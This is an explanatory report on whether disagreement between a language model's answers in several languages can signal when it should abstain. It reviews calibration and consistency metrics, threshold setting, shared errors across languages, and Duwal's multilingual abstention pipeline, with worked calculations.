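# Using disagreement between answers in several languages to decide when a language model should abstain

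## Abstention and the signals a model gives in one language

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to write by predicting what is likely to come next. It will answer almost any factual question fluently, but some of the answers will be false, and their fluency doesn't help readers tell which. Developers therefore look for other signs that an answer is unreliable, so that the system can withhold it. One possible sign is disagreement between the model's answers to the same question in several languages.

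The rule under study is to show a model's answer when its answers in several languages match and to abstain when they conflict. For example, two models might be asked in English, Marathi, Spanish and Swahili which river flows through the Indian city of Nashik. If the first model names the Godavari all four times, the rule shows that answer. If the second names the Godavari in English and Marathi, the Krishna in Spanish and the Tapi in Swahili, the rule abstains. The Godavari is correct, so abstaining withholds a correct answer from an English-speaking user, and any fair score has to include that loss.

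The example is invented, but similar conflicts occur in real models. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) tested four open models, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 4 Maverick, on the same facts in several languages, sampling each question repeatedly. The answers varied systematically across languages.

Abstention means withholding an answer, for instance by saying "I don't know", because the answer would probably be wrong. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, say that a model should ideally abstain when it would give an incorrect answer, and only then. A question is unknown to a model if the model would answer it wrongly from what it learned in training, though a larger model may answer it easily. By this definition a lucky guess counts as knowledge, so a model that knows nothing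 would still be counted as knowing the answers to about a quarter of four-option multiple-choice questions.

### Four outcomes, three scores

A system that may abstain can end up in four places on any question. It can answer and be right, answer and be wrong, withhold an answer that would have been right, or withhold one that would have been wrong. Here is an invented system on 100 questions, 60 of which its model would get right if it always answered:

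| | Model's answer is right | Model's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System answers | 55 | 15 |
| System abstains | 5 | 25 |

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, here 70%. Accuracy on answered questions is 55 out of 70, or 79%, compared with 60% when the same model answers every question. Abstain accuracy is the share of questions on which the system either answered correctly or withheld a wrong answer. Here that is 55 plus 25 out of 100, or 80%. All of these percentages are this report's own calculations.

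Most research on abstention across languages reports abstain accuracy, which can reward a model for refusing to answer. Duwal (2025), in *MKA*, points out that a very weak model could answer one question correctly, refuse all the others and still get a perfect score. In his data, the small model Gemma 2 2B got 5.5% of 200 Bengali questions right by his scoring, so a system that refused all of them would have had an abstain accuracy of 94.5% (own arithmetic). A high abstain accuracy in a language the model handles badly may therefore mean very little unless coverage is reported with it.

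As a remedy, Duwal multiplies abstain accuracy by coverage and calls the product effective accuracy. He acknowledges that this has the opposite bias, in favor of answering. The invented system above scores 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56, while the same model without abstention scores 0.60 × 1.00 = 0.60 (own arithmetic). Effective accuracy therefore ranks the system that gave 40 wrong answers above the one that gave 15.

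### Measuring confidence in one language

Before anyone turns to a second language, there are several ways to estimate from one language whether an answer is right.

Token probability comes from the model's own workings. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability as it goes. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MLINGCONF*, multiply the probabilities of the N tokens in an answer and take the N-th root, so that long answers don't look doubtful merely for being long:

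$$\text{confidence} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{1/N}$$

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 have a geometric mean of 0.76 (own arithmetic). A variant, P(True), asks the model whether its proposed answer is true and uses the probability of the word "True". Both methods need the model's internal probabilities. Feng and colleagues couldn't access these for GPT-4, so they had to leave such methods out of their GPT-4 tests.

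A developer can get a model's stated confidence without access to its internals by asking for a number, say from 0 to 100, along with the answer. But models tend to be overconfident, which *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attributes to training on human ratings. Some newer models still have this problem. In July 2026, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, using the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Several models scored worse than a calibrated random baseline, even though their accuracy was reasonable.

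A third approach uses the model's behavior instead of its reports about itself. The developer asks the same question ten times, with some randomness in the sampling, and counts how many answers match the most common one. This count can be too low because answers with the same meaning can be worded differently. Suppose the ten samples are "Godavari" four times, "the Godavari River" three times, "It is the Godavari" once and "Krishna" twice. Comparing the wording gives four different answers, although the samples name only two rivers.

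Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping the samples by meaning first. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, a judgment that a second, smaller model can make. The spread over the groups is then

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

where p(c) is the probability of group c, which a developer without access to token probabilities can replace with the group's share of the samples. The ten samples give 1.28 before grouping and 0.50 after it, and a lower number means more agreement (own arithmetic). The price is several runs of the model for every question.

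Asking a model the same question repeatedly can also fail to expose an error, because a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it every time. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that consistent errors of this kind can escape any check that relies on agreement.

### Where to put the threshold

Each of these methods produces a number, which the system compares with a threshold to decide whether to answer. If confidence reaches the threshold, the system shows the answer; otherwise, it replies "I don't know".

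The right threshold for answering depends on how harmful a mistake is. Terven and colleagues score a right answer at 1 − τ, a wrong one at −τ and an abstention at zero. An answer with probability p of being right scores p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ on average, which simplifies to p − τ, so the system should answer when p is greater than τ. With τ at 0.75, a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right one gains, and the invented system with 55 right and 15 wrong answers scores 2.5 points more than it would by always abstaining. With τ at 0.85, it scores 4.5 points less (own arithmetic). Whether a system abstains well enough therefore depends partly on how it is used.

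All this assumes that a confidence of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right, but raw scores are rarely that well calibrated. Developers have to check them against questions with known answers. Those questions must be separate from the ones used to measure the final result, because a cutoff chosen on one set of questions will fit the accidents of that set and look better than it is. Feng and colleagues kept about 200 questions per language for validation and 800 for testing. Duwal tried 50 cutoffs and kept, for each model, the one with the best average on the evaluation runs themselves, so his reported scores are probably somewhat inflated.

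Even a carefully fitted cutoff may not work on a different set of questions. In October 2026 Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to choose which of the model Qwen3-14B's answers to show, and fitted its scores on held-out questions from the English trivia collection TriviaQA. On fresh TriviaQA questions it did better than a filter using the model's own P(True) score, with coverage of 30.9% rather than 20.2% and an error rate among the answers shown of 14.5% rather than 23.0%. On NQ-Open, another English collection of factual questions, the same component with the same settings did worse than never answering.

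### Outside English

Researchers classify languages by how much text in them a model saw during training. Languages with a lot of text, such as English, French and Chinese, are called high-resource, and those with little are called low-resource. Feng and colleagues counted 8 high-resource, 11 mid-resource and 7 low-resource languages in their test sets. The low-resource languages were Bengali, Tamil, Nepali, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu and Kannada. A low-resource language can still have many speakers, as Bengali does with more than 200 million.

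Feng and colleagues (June 2024) asked Aya-13B, an open multilingual model, to state its confidence on translated exam questions. The numbers it gave were usable in high-resource languages, but in low-resource languages it gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question. No threshold can then separate the questions it should answer from those it should not, because the system would answer almost everything with a threshold below 0.8 and almost nothing with one above it. Abstain accuracy was 0.613 in high-resource languages and 0.486 in low-resource languages, where deciding by coin toss would average 0.5.

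Other models of that generation failed less completely. Xue and colleagues measured two properties of confidence, calibration error and ranking. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers. Ranking is the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. GPT-3.5's calibration error rose from 0.23 in English to 0.41 in Thai, but its ranking barely changed (0.69 and 0.68). The weakness also appeared in languages with plenty of text. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's overconfidence rate, a measure of how often its emphatically worded answers were wrong, was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin.

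Results from late 2026 differ for newer models. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested the stated confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Marathi, one of the seven languages in which Aya-13B had collapsed. Translating 750 trivia questions from English made little difference. Calibration error after answering stayed near 0.19 for GPT-5.4 and rose from 0.08 to 0.12 for Claude. On 201 questions that native speakers wrote about local events from Marathi news outlets, the error was higher, at 0.29 for GPT-5.4 and 0.26 for Claude. Kale warns that the two sets of questions differ in more than locality, so the increase can't be attributed to local knowledge alone. The signal was also weak in English, where GPT-5.4's ranking score on the trivia questions was only 0.61.

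A confidence threshold set in one language still works poorly in others. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open models that return a probability for each answer on questions with fixed options, in tasks ranging from exam knowledge to content safety. Outside English, their accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average, but their confidence fell by only 1.8. A threshold that gave 95% accuracy on accepted answers in English gave 90% in Tamil, doubling the error rate.

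Setting a separate threshold for each language fixes the problem, but Du and colleagues needed a few hundred labelled questions per language to get back to about 95%, and coverage fell to 60% in Tamil, compared with 85% in English. This is partly because confidence was also worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones in Tamil, and changing the threshold can't improve the ranking.

Abstaining can also withhold correct answers. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-6-luna sort requests to a voice assistant by what the user wanted, and accepted only results with a probability of at least 0.9. The system handled 59% of English requests, 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones. It held back a correct result on 32% of all Swahili requests, compared with 22% of English ones. Sorting requests is a different task from recalling facts,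 but in both cases a Swahili speaker would face a system that declines to help when it has the right answer.

A model's confidence in an answer given in one language can also depend on the language used to ask whether that answer is correct. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) kept the answers of ten small open models fixed and changed only the language of this instruction. Calibration error shifted by up to 0.04.

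### Two ways to bring in other languages

A better threshold only makes better use of the existing signal, but asking the model in other languages might add information. The target language is the language in which the user asks and expects the answer, and an auxiliary language is any other language used.

One family of methods compares independent answers. Duwal's pipeline translates the question into six auxiliary languages and has the model answer each version without access to its other answers. The pipeline then translates the answers back and calculates how similar they are. The decision to abstain comes from a calculation outside the model.

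The other family of methods collects feedback on a single answer. In the procedure of Feng and colleagues, the model proposes an answer, writes a paragraph in each of three languages on whether that answer is correct, and then reads the paragraphs and judges the answer true or false itself. The model sees the proposed answer throughout. Disagreement here means conflicting opinions about one answer, whereas in Duwal's pipeline it means different answers to the question.

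## Why a model's answers differ between languages and what agreement shows

Duwal's pipeline and the feedback procedure of Feng and colleagues both use conflict between languages as a sign that an answer is probably wrong. Answers can conflict because the model has learned a fact but retrieves it unreliably in some languages, or because it never learned the fact and is guessing in all of them. Abstaining makes sense only when the model is guessing.

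### Variance and bias

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, illustrate the difference with the question "When was Kreeda Bharti established?" The answer, 1992, comes from a Wikipedia article that exists only in Hindi. Gemini 2.5 Flash answers correctly in Hindi but is often wrong in Hebrew. If the model couldn't connect the Hebrew question with what it had read in Hindi, its Hebrew answers would be unrelated to 1992 and could be spread across many centuries. Piratla and colleagues call this bias. If the model makes the connection but is less confident in the answer, its Hebrew answers should scatter around 1992, which they call variance. They found variance when they sampled the question a hundred times.

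Their formal version gives each possible answer k a score z_k and multiplies all the scores by a scale α. The probability of an answer is then

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\alpha z_k}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha z_j}}$$

Variance means that the scores stay the same in another language but are multiplied by a smaller scale, which flattens the probabilities. Bias means that the scores change, so a different answer gets the highest score.

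Suppose that in the source language, where the model read the fact, the scaled scores are 3 for the right answer, 1 for a rival and 0 for two others. The right answer then has a probability of 0.81. Halving all four scores cuts that to 0.55 (own arithmetic). A single answer will now often be wrong, but the right answer is still the most likely one and will be the most common in a large enough sample. Under bias, the wrong answer is the most likely one, so more sampling only makes its lead clearer.

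It may be possible to tell the two apart by drawing many answers in each language, combining them, and checking whether the combined answers get closer to each other. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, can give a different result from combining many answers. At temperature zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash dated Kreeda Bharti to 1986 every time, while at the default setting its answers averaged 1991.7, with a spread of 8.4 years. A system that asks once per language at temperature zero may therefore record a firm disagreement about a fact that repeated sampling at the default temperature would have recovered.

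### How much of the disagreement is noise

Piratla and colleagues drew ten answers per question from models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They used two test sets. ECLeKTic has about 5,500 examples in twelve languages, all based on Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. The other set has about 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions with answer options in mixed languages. On both, the distance between the languages' combined answers shrank steadily as the number of samples rose from one to ten. Piratla and colleagues estimate that π, the share of questions without bias, is about 0.9 on ECLeKTic and 0.95 on the exam questions. On questions that ask for a year, which can be checked without judging wording, three of four models showed no statistically significant gap in accuracy between source and other languages when ten answers were combined.

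These estimates are shares of all questions, including those on which the languages never differed, so they don't measure what share of disagreements comes from bias. For example, if single answers conflict on 15% of questions and combined answers still conflict on 5%, the 5% that show bias make up a third of the original disagreements (own arithmetic).

The estimates also measure bias relative to the model's answer in the source language, which may be wrong. GPT-5 got only 64.6% of the ECLeKTic questions right in their source language. When it gives the same wrong answer in Hindi and Hebrew, the method counts the question as unbiased. A high π therefore shows that answers tend to converge across languages, whether or not they are correct.

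Variance doesn't affect all facts equally. Let p be the probability of the model's most likely answer in the source language, m the number of possible answers, and γ the scale in the other language divided by the scale in the source language. If there is no bias, Piratla and colleagues prove that the same answer has a probability in the other language of at least

$$\frac{1}{1+(m-1)^{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{\gamma}}$$

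With four possible answers and logits half as large in the other language, a source probability of 0.81 guarantees at least 0.54 in that language, 0.95 guarantees 0.72, and 0.99 guarantees 0.85 (own arithmetic). Firmly learned facts therefore usually get the same answer in both languages, and disagreement occurs mostly on weakly learned ones. This fits the experiments, in which agreement between languages rose with the model's confidence in the source language. Disagreement is thus informative even when it is only noise, because it identifies facts the model has barely learned. Repeated sampling in one language might identify many of the same facts.

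Names seem to cause much of the difference between languages. When Piratla and colleagues translated a question but left its names as written in the source language, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60–70% of the accuracy they had lost. The researchers could not explain why only some names cause problems. For example, models answered a question about the Indian site of Pavagadh correctly in almost every language, although the name appears on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

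If a model's answers vary, showing the model several forms of a question at once should make them vary less. Piratla and colleagues put the question and five translations of it into one prompt and asked for a single answer. Their score is the percentage of cases in which a model answered correctly in both the source language and the language of the question.

| Model | All languages, question alone | All languages, with translations | Hebrew and Indonesian only, question alone | Hebrew and Indonesian only, with translations |
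|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2 | 45.3 | 29.1 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.3 | 55.6 | 37.8 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 54.8 | 46.6 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.7 | 35.7 | 8.5 | 12.5 |

All five models improved overall. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the improvement came from the other languages, where accuracy rose from 49.0% to 54.5%. Accuracy in the source language fell from 59.9% to 57.6%, which is within the margin of error. The test set included the translations, so a working system would probably gain less. The last two columns cover questions from Hebrew or Indonesian articles, asked in one of those two languages, which Piratla and colleagues class as low-resource. On these questions, the translations lowered the scores of four of the five models. The questions are a small part of the test set and the numbers are noisy, but GPT-5's fall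 from 46.6 to 31.0 suggests that adding languages doesn't always reduce noise.

Other evidence suggests that noise explains less in small models. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, to judge 1,500 claims true or false in eight languages. They read each model's preference for "true" over "false" from its output scores, so random sampling played no part. The models still ranked true claims above false ones better in English than in the other languages, by an average of 0.046 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The researchers then trained simple classifiers (probes) to read the truth of a claim from each model's internal activations. The probes did worse outside English by 0.026, which suggests that the models encode the facts less well in those languages. The remaining 0.021 of the gap came from the models failing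 to use what they had encoded when they judged the claims.

The English lead was 0.116 for Llama-3B and 0.130 for Mistral-7B, but only 0.014 for Llama-70B and 0.006 for Qwen-32B. In Arabic, Llama-3B's verdicts were close to chance at 0.523, although a probe on the same model reached 0.871. More samples won't fix that kind of failure. The small gaps in the large models are consistent with Piratla and colleagues' view that noise is the main cause of differences between languages.

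In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on facts that Wikipedia covers in every language they used. On about 18,000 queries in thirteen languages, direct answers were right 54.6% of the time. Taking the majority answer after reasoning thirteen times in the question's own language raised this to 61.2%, while reasoning once in each of the thirteen languages raised it to 72.3%. If the errors were only random variation around the right answer, repetition in one language should have produced more of this gain. The models seem able to recall some of these facts in one language but not in another.

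In either case, a system that abstains whenever languages disagree loses facts that pooling the answers would often recover. Pooling also misses some right answers. At least one of the thirteen attempts was right on 86.3% of queries, and on about 14% of queries the majority outvoted a right answer (own arithmetic), although Diskind and colleagues caution that some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses.

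### What unanimity is worth

A simple probability calculation shows how much an agreement rule can achieve. Suppose a system asks a language model each four-option question in four languages. On 60% of the questions, the model answers correctly in each language with probability 0.9. On the rest, it picks each option equally often. For simplicity, the first group counts as known and the second as unknown, although a quarter of the answers in the second group will be right.

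The model answers correctly in all four languages on 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the known questions. On unknown questions, its four answers agree by chance 4 × 0.25⁴ of the time, or about 1.6%. In 1,000 questions, that makes about 394 known questions and 6 unknown ones where all four answers agree, so about 98% of the questions with full agreement are known.

Suppose the model has learned something false on 30% of the unknown questions and gives that same wrong answer in every language. The number of unknown questions with unanimous answers rises from 6 to about 124, and the share of questions with unanimous answers that are known falls to 76%. The table includes questions on which the languages disagree. All figures were calculated for this report.

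| How the four answers split | Share of known questions | Share of unknown questions, no shared errors | Chance that the question is known, no shared errors | Chance that the question is known, 30% shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 65.6% | 1.6% | 98% | 76% |
| Three agree | 29.2% | 18.8% | 70% | 77% |
| No three agree | 5.2% | 79.7% | 9% | 12% |

Without shared errors, a rule that requires all four languages to agree is very reliable, but coverage is only 40%, and the model knows the answers to about a third of the questions the rule withholds. With shared errors, coverage rises to 52% even though the model knows no more than before. Unanimous answers are then no more reliable than those on which three languages agree, because a shared error always appears in all four languages, while the model sometimes gets a fact it knows wrong in one of them. Requiring the fourth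 language to agree therefore reduces coverage without making the answers more reliable.

These calculations assume that, given whether the model knows a fact, its answers in different languages are independent, apart from the shared errors added by hand. Real answers will violate this assumption, which can make the rule look better or worse. For example, if the model is always right on half of the known questions and right 80% of the time on the other half, the average is still 0.9, but unanimity on known questions rises from 66% to 70%, so the rule looks better. It looks worse when guesses lean toward one option, which can happen even if the model has no firm false belief. If a plausible wrong option attracts 70% of the guesses and the other three options 10% each, the four languages agree on 24% of unknown questions instead of 1.6%, and only 80% of unanimous questions are known (own arithmetic).

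Chance agreement is rarer on open-ended questions. With twenty equally likely answers, four independent guesses would all match once in 8,000 questions (own arithmetic). When all four answers agree but are wrong, the errors therefore nearly always have a common cause.

The way a system asks a question can also keep the answers from being independent. When Diskind and colleagues had a model work through a question in several languages within one response, the answer stayed the same after the first change of language in 99% of cases. Four answers obtained that way are close to one answer repeated, so the calculation above doesn't apply to them.

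### How often languages share a wrong answer

The 30% in the example is an assumption, and direct measurements are scarce. But comparing agreement with accuracy gives a lower bound on shared wrong answers. A model's answers in two languages can't both be right more often than the average of its accuracies in those languages, so any agreement beyond that average must be on wrong answers.

*MuBench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model chose the same option, right or wrong, when asked the same question in different languages, across 61 languages. On translated exam questions, the open model Gemma 3 27B chose the same option in 58.7% of comparisons, and its average accuracy was 36.5%. It must therefore have given the same wrong answer in both languages in at least 22% of comparisons, and Qwen2.5-72B in at least 17% (own arithmetic).

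These minimums don't prove a common cause, because wrong guesses often coincide when there are only four options. If Gemma had failed on exactly the same questions in both languages and picked wrong options at random, it would have given the same wrong answer in 21% of comparisons (own arithmetic), almost as often as the minimum. Han and colleagues also tested the models before any training to follow instructions, and took the completed sentence with the highest probability as the model's answer. A model could therefore choose an option with familiar wording in many languages even without a false belief. On BMLAMA, a collection of single facts, neither model's agreement exceeded its accuracy, so the bound gives no information.

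It also doesn't help much with GPT-4o, which had 70.0% accuracy and 68.4% agreement on the exam questions. The model could have given the same wrong answer in two languages on anywhere from zero to 14% of the questions. At zero, every matching answer would be correct, while at 14%, about a fifth of them would be wrong (own arithmetic).

Errors that a model repeats within one language are better documented. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent when fifteen random samples and the model's default answer all have the same wrong meaning. They tested Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion. On science questions, self-consistent errors were about as frequent or slightly more frequent in larger models, while other errors were much rarer.

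As Terven and colleagues warned, checks based on agreement miss self-consistent errors. In separating Qwen2.5-7B's right answers from its errors on TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.91 for inconsistent errors but 0.45, slightly worse than chance, for self-consistent ones. Comparing answers with a different model was more useful, because Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

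Asking a model the same question in a second language is probably a more independent check than sampling again in English, but a less independent one than asking a second model. The second language can draw on different training text, as the results of Diskind and colleagues suggest, but the weights are the same, and people repeat many popular misconceptions in more than one language. Measuring how often the model repeats its self-consistent English errors in the second language would be more useful than measuring overall agreement, because sampling in English misses those errors.

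### Consistency without accuracy

Studies often report that a method made a model more consistent across languages. Some of that improvement is automatic, since two right answers to the same question will normally match. To separate the two effects, Diskind and colleagues sorted pairs of answers into three states: both right, one right, and both wrong. They measured how often the pairs in each state agreed under the old method, then applied those rates to the new method's mix of states:

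$$\text{expected agreement} = \sum_{s} P_{\text{old}}(\text{agree}\mid s)\,P_{\text{new}}(s)$$

With direct questions, 49.8% of pairs of answers agreed. Agreement rose to 74.1% when the model reasoned in thirteen languages. Greater accuracy alone would have raised it to 68.1%, which leaves six points unexplained. The unexplained part was 1.7 points when the model reasoned in the question's own language and 4.3 points when it chose a language itself.

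Most of the six-point rise in agreement probably comes from pairs in which both answers are wrong, because two right answers already agree almost always and a right answer almost never agrees with a wrong one. At 72.3% accuracy, both answers can be wrong in at most about 28% of pairs. If all the extra agreement comes from those pairs, their rate of agreement must have risen by more than 20 points (own arithmetic).

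A possible explanation is that the method answered every question by a vote over reasoning in the same thirteen languages, whatever language the question was in. If the vote picks a false answer to the Japanese version of a question, it is likely to pick the same one for the Italian version. A system that pools answers before checking whether they agree will create agreement by pooling, so an abstention check has to compare the answers before the system pools them.

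Agreement also varies with the kind of fact. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (July 2026) compares the full spread of a model's answers in two languages instead of its most common answer in each. Its measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, compares two distributions P and Q with their average M:

$$d = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k\log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k}+\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k\log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}}$$

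Identical distributions have a distance of 0, and distributions with no answer in common have a distance of 1. If a model answers "Godavari" nine times out of ten in English and six times out of ten in Spanish, and "Krishna" otherwise, the distance is 0.30 (own arithmetic). "Godavari" is the most common answer in both languages, so comparing only the top answers would show no disagreement.

Across the four open models in that study, the average distance ran from 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean. It varied more with the kind of question, and was 0.13 for capitals, 0.36 for religions and 0.41 for people's occupations. These figures don't measure whether the answers were right, and many people have more than one correct occupation. A single agreement threshold for all questions would reject far more questions about occupations than about capitals, regardless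 of how much the model knew about either.

### Training models to agree

Developers generally want a model to give the same answer in every language, and some train for it. CALM, a method from January 2025, samples answers to a question in several languages, treats the most consistent one as correct, and trains the model to prefer it to the rest, so no one has to supply the true answer. The training spreads the answer given in most languages to the others, whether that answer is right or wrong.

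The second effect would make an agreement check less reliable even if accuracy improved overall. If training turned every three-to-one split into a unanimous answer in the four-language example without shared errors, unanimity would rise from 66% to 95% of known questions and from 1.6% to 20% of unknown ones. Coverage would rise from 40% to 65%, but the share of unanimous questions that are known would fall from 98% to 88%. If training made the languages agree on every question, that share would be 60%, the same as for all questions, and agreement would no longer help identify known questions (own arithmetic).

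The claim that such training weakens the check is an inference, based on the assumption that what the model learns on training questions, including errors, carries over to new ones. One could test this by running the same abstention rule on a model before and after the training and comparing error rates at equal coverage.

There is evidence that agreement can increase without a matching gain in accuracy. The steering study trained small add-ons for Gemma 3 12B so that the model, when asked in English, would prefer the answers it gave in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The training pairs did not depend on which answer was true. The English answers moved closer to those in the other language in all nine comparisons; in one, the distance to the German answers fell from 0.52 to 0.46.

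Ahmad and colleagues compare two methods that adjust a model's internal activations while it answers, making the activations for other languages more like those for English. One of them, latent-space intervention, raised agreement with English by 1.02 points and accuracy by 0.44 on a set of factual questions. Their own method raised agreement by 5.48 points and accuracy by 5.63. With latent-space intervention, agreement rose more than twice as much as accuracy, so a larger share of the added agreement could be on wrong answers.

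Ordinary training data can have a similar effect. Han and colleagues trained six small models on English and Chinese text. For several of the models, they replaced some of this text with English passages paired with their Chinese translations. The paired text improved accuracy and consistency, mostly through gains in Chinese. Developers seldom disclose how much translated text they trained a model on, so a user can't easily tell how independent its answers in different languages are. An agreement threshold chosen for one model may need refitting for its successor, even if the successor is more accurate in every language.

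## Asking the question in several languages and comparing the answers

Duwal's March 2025 pipeline, Multilingual Knowledge Abstention (MKA), compares a model's answers to a multiple-choice question asked in several languages. It also chooses which answer to show, which may differ from the one the model would have given in the user's language. Any gain can therefore come from abstaining well or from picking better answers.

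### From question to decision

First, a translation model translates the question and its four options from the target language into six auxiliary languages. Duwal used a compressed, 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200, an open translation model. The language model then gets each version in a separate prompt, and the pipeline extracts the answer from each reply. The language model never sees the question in the target language unless that language is also in the auxiliary set. Finally, the translation model translates all six answers back into the target language.

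The model answers only once per language, at a low temperature, so random variation can look like firm disagreement between the languages, as it did for the founding date of Kreeda Bharti.

The pipeline next picks the answer that is most similar to all the others. It represents each answer by a vector v that counts the short runs of characters (n-grams) in its text, and measures the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

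$$i^{*}=\arg\max_{i}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{v_i\cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}$$

This step compares spelling, not meaning. If the runs are pairs of adjacent letters, "cortex" has a similarity of 0.8 to "vortex" but only 0.11 to "outer layer of the brain" (own arithmetic). This does little harm when the model copies one of four fixed options, but the step could pick the wrong answer when the model writes answers in free text.

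To score its confidence in the selected answer, the pipeline uses a measure of meaning. A separate model converts each answer into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If e_s is the embedding of the selected answer and e_1 to e_m are the embeddings of the others, the confidence is

$$c_f=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos(e_s,e_i),\qquad w_i=\begin{cases}1.5 & \text{if }\cos(e_s,e_i)>0.8\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

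Duwal added the weight of 1.5 on the assumption that a few very similar answers are better evidence than many dissimilar ones. The pipeline shows the selected answer if the confidence reaches a cutoff and otherwise abstains.

With six languages there are five comparisons. Suppose the similarities are 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. The first three get the extra weight of 1.5, so the confidence is (1.425 + 1.425 + 1.35 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 5 = 0.94. If the similarities are 0.95, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, only the first gets the extra weight, and the confidence is 0.565. With a cutoff of 0.70, the system shows the answer in the first case and abstains in the second (own arithmetic).

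The confidence also isn't a probability, because the weight can push it above 1. Six identical answers score 1.5, although Duwal only tried cutoffs between 0 and 1. A tiny change in similarity can also change the sum a lot, since a comparison at 0.80 adds 0.80 and one at 0.81 adds 1.215 (own arithmetic).

Duwal gives one question in full. The English version asks which part of the brain is least developed at birth and offers the visual system, the cortex, the brain stem and the cerebellum as options. The model correctly chose the cortex in English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Portuguese, even though the German version had "Synapse" in place of "visual system". When the answers were translated back into English, the French one became "[Cortex] What is it?" and the Spanish "corteza" became "crust", so the five similarities were 1.000, 0.496, 0.185, 1.000 and 1.000. The formula gives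 1.036 (own arithmetic), but Duwal reports a confidence of 1.000, perhaps because his code caps the score.

### How much agreement the cutoff requires

Duwal's cutoffs ranged from 0.58 for Qwen 2.5 7B to 0.70 for Aya Expanse 8B. Suppose that matching answers have a similarity of 1 and different answers a similarity of 0.2, close to the 0.185 between "cortex" and "crust". If three of the six languages agree, the confidence is (1.5 + 1.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 5 = 0.72, which is above every cutoff, but if only two agree, it is 0.46, which is below them all.

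Three matching answers out of six is weak evidence when there are only four options. If the model guesses independently in each language, at least three answers will match 65% of the time, and the pipeline would answer instead of abstaining. A cutoff of 0.75 would require four matching answers, which happens by chance 15% of the time, and a cutoff of 1.0 would require five, which happens 2% of the time (all own arithmetic).

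Real similarities are messier, and translation errors make the rule stricter by hiding agreement. Duwal chose the low cutoffs to maximize effective accuracy, which he defines as abstain accuracy multiplied by coverage. This measure favors answering over abstaining.

### The experiment and its headline gains

Duwal tested five open models: Aya Expanse 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, and Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, the largest in a compressed form. He used 200 exam questions from a multilingual version of the MMLU test in each of six target languages: Bengali, English, Swahili, Yoruba, Japanese and Indonesian. He tested each model in each target language with three sets of six auxiliary languages, one high-resource, one mid-resource and one low-resource. For comparison, he asked each model the questions once in the target language without letting it abstain.

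Answers couldn't be matched by option letter after translation, so an answer counted as right if its embedding had a similarity of at least 0.85 to that of the correct option. The abstract reports an accuracy improvement of 71.2% for Bengali and 15.5% for English. Both are relative gains in effective accuracy, which equals ordinary accuracy when a system never abstains.

The Bengali figure compares two different models. Gemma 2 27B scored 0.4195 with the pipeline, while the best score without it was Qwen's 0.245. Gemma scored 0.155 without the pipeline, so by my calculation its own gain was 171%. The English figure compares Gemma 2 27B with itself: it scored 0.7162 with the pipeline and 0.62 without it.

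A larger gain isn't necessarily better evidence, because something was wrong with the Bengali baseline. All five models scored between 0.055 and 0.245, below the 0.25 expected from choosing randomly among four options. The models may have replied in a form that matched none of the options, or the similarity test may have rejected right answers. A pipeline that produces answers that are easier to match to the options would then score higher even if the model knew no more and the abstention rule added nothing.

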